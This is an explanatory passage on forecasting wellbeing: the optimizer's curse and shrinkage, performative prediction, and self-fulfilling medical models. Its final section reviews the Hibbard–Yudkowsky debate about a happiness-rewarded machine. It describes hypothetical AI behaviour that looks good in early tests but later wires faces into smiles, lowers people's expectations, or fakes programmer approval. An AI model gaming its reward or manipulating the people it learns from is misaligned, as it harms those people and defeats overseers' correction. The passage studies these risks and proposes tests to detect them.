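The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for options that differ, because a simulation error had made the overestimate look smaller. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first printed. If they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

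Checking that a model's errors average zero can't reveal the curse, since the errors for the ten cities do average zero. Calibration is better protection. If outcomes averaged 8.5 in cities with a forecast of 8.5, even when that forecast was the highest of ten, the woman would have no reason to expect disappointment. But developers mostly check calibration across people, not across the options open to one person.

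Suppose a model captures lasting differences in wellbeing between people, which have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The true outcomes of each person's options have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's errors about those options have a standard deviation of 0.15. If people end up in their options by chance, someone whose forecast is one point above average will score about 0.94 points above average, so the model looks nearly calibrated. But when one person compares ten options, the highest forecast is typically 0.28 points above the average for that person's options, while the true outcome of that option is typically only 0.09 points above their average.

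Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each forecast towards a prior estimate, such as the average for options of that kind, before choosing. The share of the distance to keep is

α = 1/(1 + (σ_error/σ_real)²),

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the forecast errors and σ_real that of the real differences between options. For the ten equal cities σ_real is zero, so α is zero and every forecast shrinks to 7. In the second example α is 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 0.31, which reduces the forecast advantage of 0.28 points to the correct 0.09.

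Shrinking forecasts toward the same prior estimate can change which option ranks first only if some forecasts are more uncertain than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated thirty charitable projects that were equally good on average, half of them well studied and half poorly studied, with estimation errors four times as large. Choosing the highest estimate led to a poorly studied project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. After shrinkage, 90% of the choices were well-studied projects, and the choice between the two kinds was right about 75% of the time. The woman faces the same problem if one of her options is a way of life that few people in the panel have tried.

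The correction requires a value for σ_error, the standard deviation of the forecast errors, which nobody has measured at thirty years for forecasts of what an action will do. Suppose the true differences between options have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A forecast advantage of one point then corresponds to an expected real advantage of 0.5 points if σ_error is 0.5, 0.2 points if it is 1, and 0.06 points if it is 2. A developer could measure a σ_error of 0.5 in a two-year trial and still have no way of knowing which value applies to forecasts for 2056.

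Shared errors complicate the correction further. An unforeseen recession that lowers satisfaction equally in all ten cities doesn't affect which one looks best, so a developer who counts it as ten independent errors will shrink the forecasts too much. In practice, people often use judgement to decide how much to correct. For example, titotal reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from one experiment. The woman could also get a new forecast for the winning city from a model built on different data. If that model's errors are independent of the first model's, the new forecast won't tend to be too high just because the city was chosen for its high first forecast.

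### When a forecast changes its own outcome

A woman who reads that she will probably be dissatisfied if she stays married may put less effort into the marriage, which then fails. Another may read the same forecast, get help and stay happily married, so the forecast was useful even though the outcome it predicted didn't happen. Institutions can also respond to forecasts in ways that change outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Forecasts might even change how people rate their lives, since someone told to expect an 8 might rate a good life lower for falling short of it.

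Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), all predictions about people are performative, though a forecast that nobody sees or acts on does not influence its outcome.

Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use the model with those settings. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

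average error of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average error of θ on D(θ*), for every θ.

No other settings would have predicted better in the world that using θ* produced, so retraining on outcomes from that world would leave the model unchanged. The performatively optimal settings have the smallest error when each model is scored in the world that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, whose chance of heads can stand for a person's chance of answering 7 or more at age 60. Suppose half of people had a good start in life and half a poor one. If everyone received a forecast of 50%, 60% of those with a good start and 40% of those with a poor start would answer 7 or more. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the person's real chance moves 0.3 points in the same direction.

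| Forecasts | Good start: forecast and real chance | Poor start: forecast and real chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone told 50% | 50%, 60% | 50%, 40% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 64%, 64% | 36%, 36% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75%, 67.5% | 25%, 32.5% | 0.225 |

The stable forecasts are perfectly calibrated but not the most accurate. The optimal ones exaggerate, which drives the groups further apart and makes outcomes easier to predict. They are also the worst for people with a poor start, whose chance of reaching 7 falls from 40% to 32.5%.

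Stable forecasts can be far less accurate than this. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that developers can always find calibrated forecasts, even when people react against them, but that such forecasts may account for none of the variance in outcomes. If forecasts were entirely self-fulfilling, giving everyone a 50% chance of being satisfied would be calibrated and stable, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Giving everyone either 100% or 0% would reduce the error to zero, so developers couldn't use accuracy to choose between a forecast that made everyone satisfied and one that made everyone miserable.

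*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual claim. To establish optimality, a developer would have to know what would have happened to a whole society under other forecasts, which is again unobserved.

Retraining on thirty-year outcomes would take too long to reach even stability. In the example, if the model first forecasts 60% for people with a good start, 63% of them would reach 7. If it is then retrained to forecast 63%, 63.9% would, and further retraining would move the result towards 64.3%. The second of those results would arrive in 2086. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever people use it, which cohort shift would violate. Backtests don't help here, because nobody in the old panels had seen a forecast from the model.

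Using accurate forecasts to choose medical treatments can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from them, even though they respond best to it. They die sooner as a result, and the model then separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

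Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simple setting where doctors had previously treated everybody or nobody, a model calibrated both before and after doctors adopt it has changed no outcomes. Doctors either kept treating patients as before or changed treatment only where that made no difference. A drop in accuracy after release may therefore be a good sign.

One recommended way to test a medical prediction model is to give a random selection of doctors access to it and compare their patients with those of the other doctors. A developer of wellbeing forecasts could likewise show forecasts to a random half of users and keep the other half's forecasts sealed. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the model is when it has no influence, and the difference in satisfaction between the halves would show whether seeing forecasts helps people. The British trial of chatbot advice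 followed people for at most three weeks, so a comparison lasting even five years would be a large advance.

### A machine rewarded for predicted happiness

Selection and influence would both be far stronger in the kind of machine Hibbard proposed, whose values come from a learned ability to recognise happiness. It could search many more options than a person choosing a city, and could change people's lives far more than a forecast on a screen could.

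Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, argues that such a machine would fail disastrously. Suppose it learns from photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and of frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative, and later encounters a microscopic picture of a smiling face. The picture is a smile under one concept that fits all the training photographs, but not under another. The photographs can't determine which concept the machine has learned, because that depends on how it generalises. People exclude the tiny face because they know what they wanted the concept for, and the photographs don't contain that knowledge.

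Yudkowsky then supposes that the machine does learn exactly what people call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can get more by wiring people's faces into smiles. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore be no evidence of good behaviour later.

Yudkowsky's objection goes beyond the optimizer's curse. He is concerned that a powerful machine will find options unlike any in its training, where the forecast errors could be of any size. If the errors were instead bell-shaped with a constant spread, even the highest forecast among a million equally good options would be only about 4.9 standard deviations too high.

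Hibbard had already replied, in his 2005 essay, to an early version of the argument in which the machine fills the world with smiling dolls. He called it absurd to assume that people could recognise happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine. He wrote that people constantly relearn how to read one another's expressions, and that machines must keep relearning any category their values depend on.

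Hibbard (2006) made the reply more specific in an email discussion. He wrote that a fair test should assume a machine that recognises emotions as well as any human and keeps relearning as humans change. The machine should also model what makes each person happy in the long term, average people's happiness so that it gains nothing from creating more of them, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gains nothing from killing unhappy people. His correspondent objected that the machine could leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard answered that most people associate long-term life satisfaction with love, meaningful work and an active life, so they wouldn't recognise this as satisfaction, and that the machine would share their judgement.

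This is a good answer to the tiny smiling faces, since a capable machine could surely tell them from happy people, but it is less convincing once the machine can influence the people it learns from. Suppose the machine lowers people's expectations because that is easier than improving their lives. Each time it relearns, more people describe a narrow life as satisfying, until its model of satisfaction matches theirs and relearning changes nothing. This outcome would be performatively stable and possibly terrible. Hibbard's 2004 amendment let human agreement reinforce the definition of happiness, and Yudkowsky makes the related point that the machine could then manufacture things that resemble programmers saying yes.

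Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because the fact that many concepts fit the training data doesn't show that a machine will learn a bad one. He accepts that the result depends on how the machine generalises. The harder question for Hibbard is whether a machine that recognises what people mean by satisfaction would also pursue it and let people correct its mistakes.

A long-run backtest could test part of Hibbard's reply. A researcher could train two models to recognise satisfaction from panel records up to 1994, freeze one, retrain the other every year, and compare their accuracy on later records up to 2024. If the frozen model got steadily worse while the retrained one stayed accurate, that would support relearning as a remedy for gradual change. If both got worse, that would count against Hibbard's reply even with no powerful machine involved.

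But success wouldn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expects the machine to do well under such conditions. The panel includes only lives that were possible between 1984 and 2024, and no machine was changing those lives to raise its score.

Randomised trials that gradually increase the number of options a model searches would be more informative. The model could recommend the best of 10 options to some people, the best of 100 to others and the best of 1,000 to a third group. If the options were equally good and the forecast errors were independent and normally distributed around zero, the forecasts for the recommended options would be too high by an average of 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations of the error. Overestimates that grew much faster than this would suggest that wider searches were finding options whose benefits the model greatly overestimates. People would learn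 this while the model was still weak enough for them to stop using it. Slower growth would be reassuring only about options that people can already choose.
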